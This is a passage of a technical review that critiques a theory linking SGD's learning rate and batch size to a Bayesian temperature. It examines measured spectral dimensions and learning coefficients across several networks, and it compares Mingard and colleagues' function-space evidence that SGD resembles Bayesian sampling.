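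The agreement is weak evidence for the formula for D, because fitting ξ is the same as fitting the temperature. For any walk dimension above 2, ξ can be chosen to give any positive D. At d_walk = 4, for instance, ξ = 0.5 gives T = 4n, while ξ = 22.6 gives T = 1 for 512 examples. The small divergences support the claim that one adjustable temperature can bring the two sets of samples close together on the quantity compared. A test of the formula would fix ξ in one experiment and then use that value to predict D for other learning rates, batch sizes and networks.

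The sampler also depended on SGD, because it started at SGD's best solutions. Its step size was 0.00001, so in the SGLD convention of the previous section, a weight with no gradient would move only about 0.3 over 10,000 steps. Hitchcock and Hoogland cite negative results suggesting that SGLD is unlikely to converge globally on degenerate losses. Starting it near a solution is therefore reasonable, but the comparison then covers only the neighbourhoods that SGD had already found.

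### The measured dimensions

To measure d_s, Hennick and De Baerdemacker fit a straight line to log R(t) against log t and set its slope equal to d_s/(2λ). The intercept is log K, the constant missing from D. If λ is steady during the fit, it also cancels from the temperature, because the exponent in D contains only the ratio 2λ/d_s, which is one over the slope. An error in λ then produces a matching error in d_s and leaves D unchanged, so the measured D depends on how fast the weights spread and not on the learning coefficient.

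The cancellation also makes the inequality d_s ≤ λ equivalent to a slope of at most ½, meaning that the weights spread no faster than in ordinary diffusion. The proof argues that a walk dimension of 2 would require a constant loss, but ordinary Langevin motion in a quadratic valley has a walk dimension of 2 over short distances. An earlier version of the proof appeals directly to the observed sub-diffusion. The plots in which d_s stays below λ therefore confirm that the weights spread slowly, which the theory had already assumed.

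The table lists some of the paper's measurements. The last two columns are calculated from them, using ξ = 0.5 from the moons experiment for illustration. The language models, which write simple children's stories, come from a test with the Adam optimiser. The convolutional and residual networks classify CIFAR-10 images.

| Network | λ | d_s | Walk dimension, 2λ/d_s | D = T/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
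| TinyStories-1M, language | 32.1 | 36.6 | 1.75 | 0.84 |
| TinyLlama-15M, language | 77.0 | 48.1 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| TinyStories-33M, language | 40 | 32.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Convolutional, 1,184 parameters | 2.6 | 0.085 | 61 | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Convolutional, 94,304 parameters | 11.8 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| Convolutional, 372,928 parameters | 16.2 | 7.5 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Residual, 831,616 parameters | 24.8 | 5.8 | 8.5 | 93 |

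For one of the language models, d_s exceeds λ, which violates the inequality. Hennick and De Baerdemacker say the theory is less consistent for Adam, which rescales the step for each weight and so changes the geometry in which SGD moves. The power law still fitted the language models' displacements well, with r² between 0.97 and 0.99.

Repeated runs of one network are harder to reconcile with a temperature. Fifty copies of the same MNIST network, trained on the same data with the same η and B, ended with similar λ, between 18 and 24, but their d_s ranged from −0.3 to 15.5. At ξ = 0.5, D would be about 2 for one of the fastest-spreading copies, about 14 for a typical one and more than 500 million for the copy with d_s = 1.46. Identical runs that shared a stationary distribution would all have the same temperature. Hennick and De Baerdemacker attribute the negative d_s values to negative estimates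 of λ near the start of training, when the fit does not separate fast early motion from slow late motion.

The estimates of λ are also rough. Each came from one SGLD chain of 400 steps, with none discarded. A chain that short doesn't settle in the flatter directions, so the estimates are probably too low.

### The assumed steady state

The slow spreading is evidence against a steady state. In a steady state the average distance from the starting point stays constant, but the theory's exponents come from a period when this distance is still growing. The language model runs were also very short, at 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.00001. Under plain SGD at that rate, only directions with curvature above about 100 would have time to settle.

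The weights may also slow down because gradient noise vanishes in networks that can fit every example. In that case the temperature falls towards zero during training, whereas D at ξ = 0.5 rises as the motion slows. Measuring both the gradient noise and the displacement would distinguish the two explanations.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker state several limits of their theory. It relies on observed sub-diffusion, and they concede that a contrived dataset could produce ordinary diffusion instead. It describes large-scale motion and ignores small structures in the loss. It does not cover extreme settings in which noise significantly affects the dynamics, and modeling sudden jumps in the weights would require another term in the equation. They also prove that if the displacement has even a small component that grows in proportion to time, no stationary distribution exists in an unbounded space.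 Reflecting boundaries would restore one but make the dynamics more complicated.

The preprint's abstract presents the local steady state as a result for SGD under reasonable settings and mentions experimental evidence. The conference abstract of *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2026) limits the result to "vanilla SGD", adds "(if it exists)" after the steady state, and omits the sentence about experiments. The formulas for the steady state and for T = nD are the same in the earlier and later preprints, but the experiments changed. The earlier preprint relied mainly on MNIST and reported that d_s varied little between runs of the same architecture, which the later table of fifty runs contradicts.

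### Comparing functions instead of weights

Hennick and De Baerdemacker say their result explains an earlier finding that SGD resembles Bayesian sampling. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2021) compared the functions that trained networks compute rather than their weights. It defined a function by the labels it assigns to a small test set, so for two-class MNIST with 100 test images there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions.

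They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units a million times from random starting weights, on 10,000 images, and stopped each run at the first epoch with no training errors. To estimate the Bayesian probabilities, they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process that approximates a very wide network. The two methods shared 913 functions, which made up 97.70% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the Bayesian probability. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under each method. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

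Mingard and colleagues did not match a temperature to η/B in this comparison. For cross-entropy, they used a likelihood that is 1 if a function fits every training label and 0 otherwise. Raising 0 or 1 to any positive power changes nothing, so every temperature gives the same posterior. The million-run comparison used squared loss and a Gaussian likelihood. The assumed noise variance could act as a temperature there, but they did not derive it from SGD's settings.

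The agreement has more to do with how much of the parameter space each function occupies than with SGD's noise. Mingard and colleagues suggest that some functions occupy many orders of magnitude more of the parameter space than others, and that training from a random start is therefore far more likely to reach them. This argument doesn't require training to reach a steady state. They warn that analogies with statistical mechanics may hold only over prohibitively long times, and their own runs stopped as soon as the network fitted the data. The functions found in a calculation for gradient descent with an infinitely small learning rate, which has no minibatch noise, still accounted for 65.8% of SGD's probability. A posterior with T ≥ n can't explain the close match either, because it would put most of its probability on functions that fit the training data badly.

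The learning rate and batch size had smaller effects. With Adam and cross-entropy, average test error rose from 1.13% at a batch size of 32 to 2.20% at 128 and 2.67% at 512. Raising the learning rate fourfold at 512 lowered the error to 2.14%, close to the value at 128, as one would expect if only η/B mattered. With squared loss, larger batches gave lower error.

The match was much weaker when Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels. The functions that both methods found then made up 99.3% of the Bayesian probability but only 24.3% of the optimiser's, and average test error was 13.4% for the optimiser and 5.8% for the Gaussian process. They attribute this to noisy labels, which make the differences in volume between functions smaller and so let other factors have more influence on where training ends.
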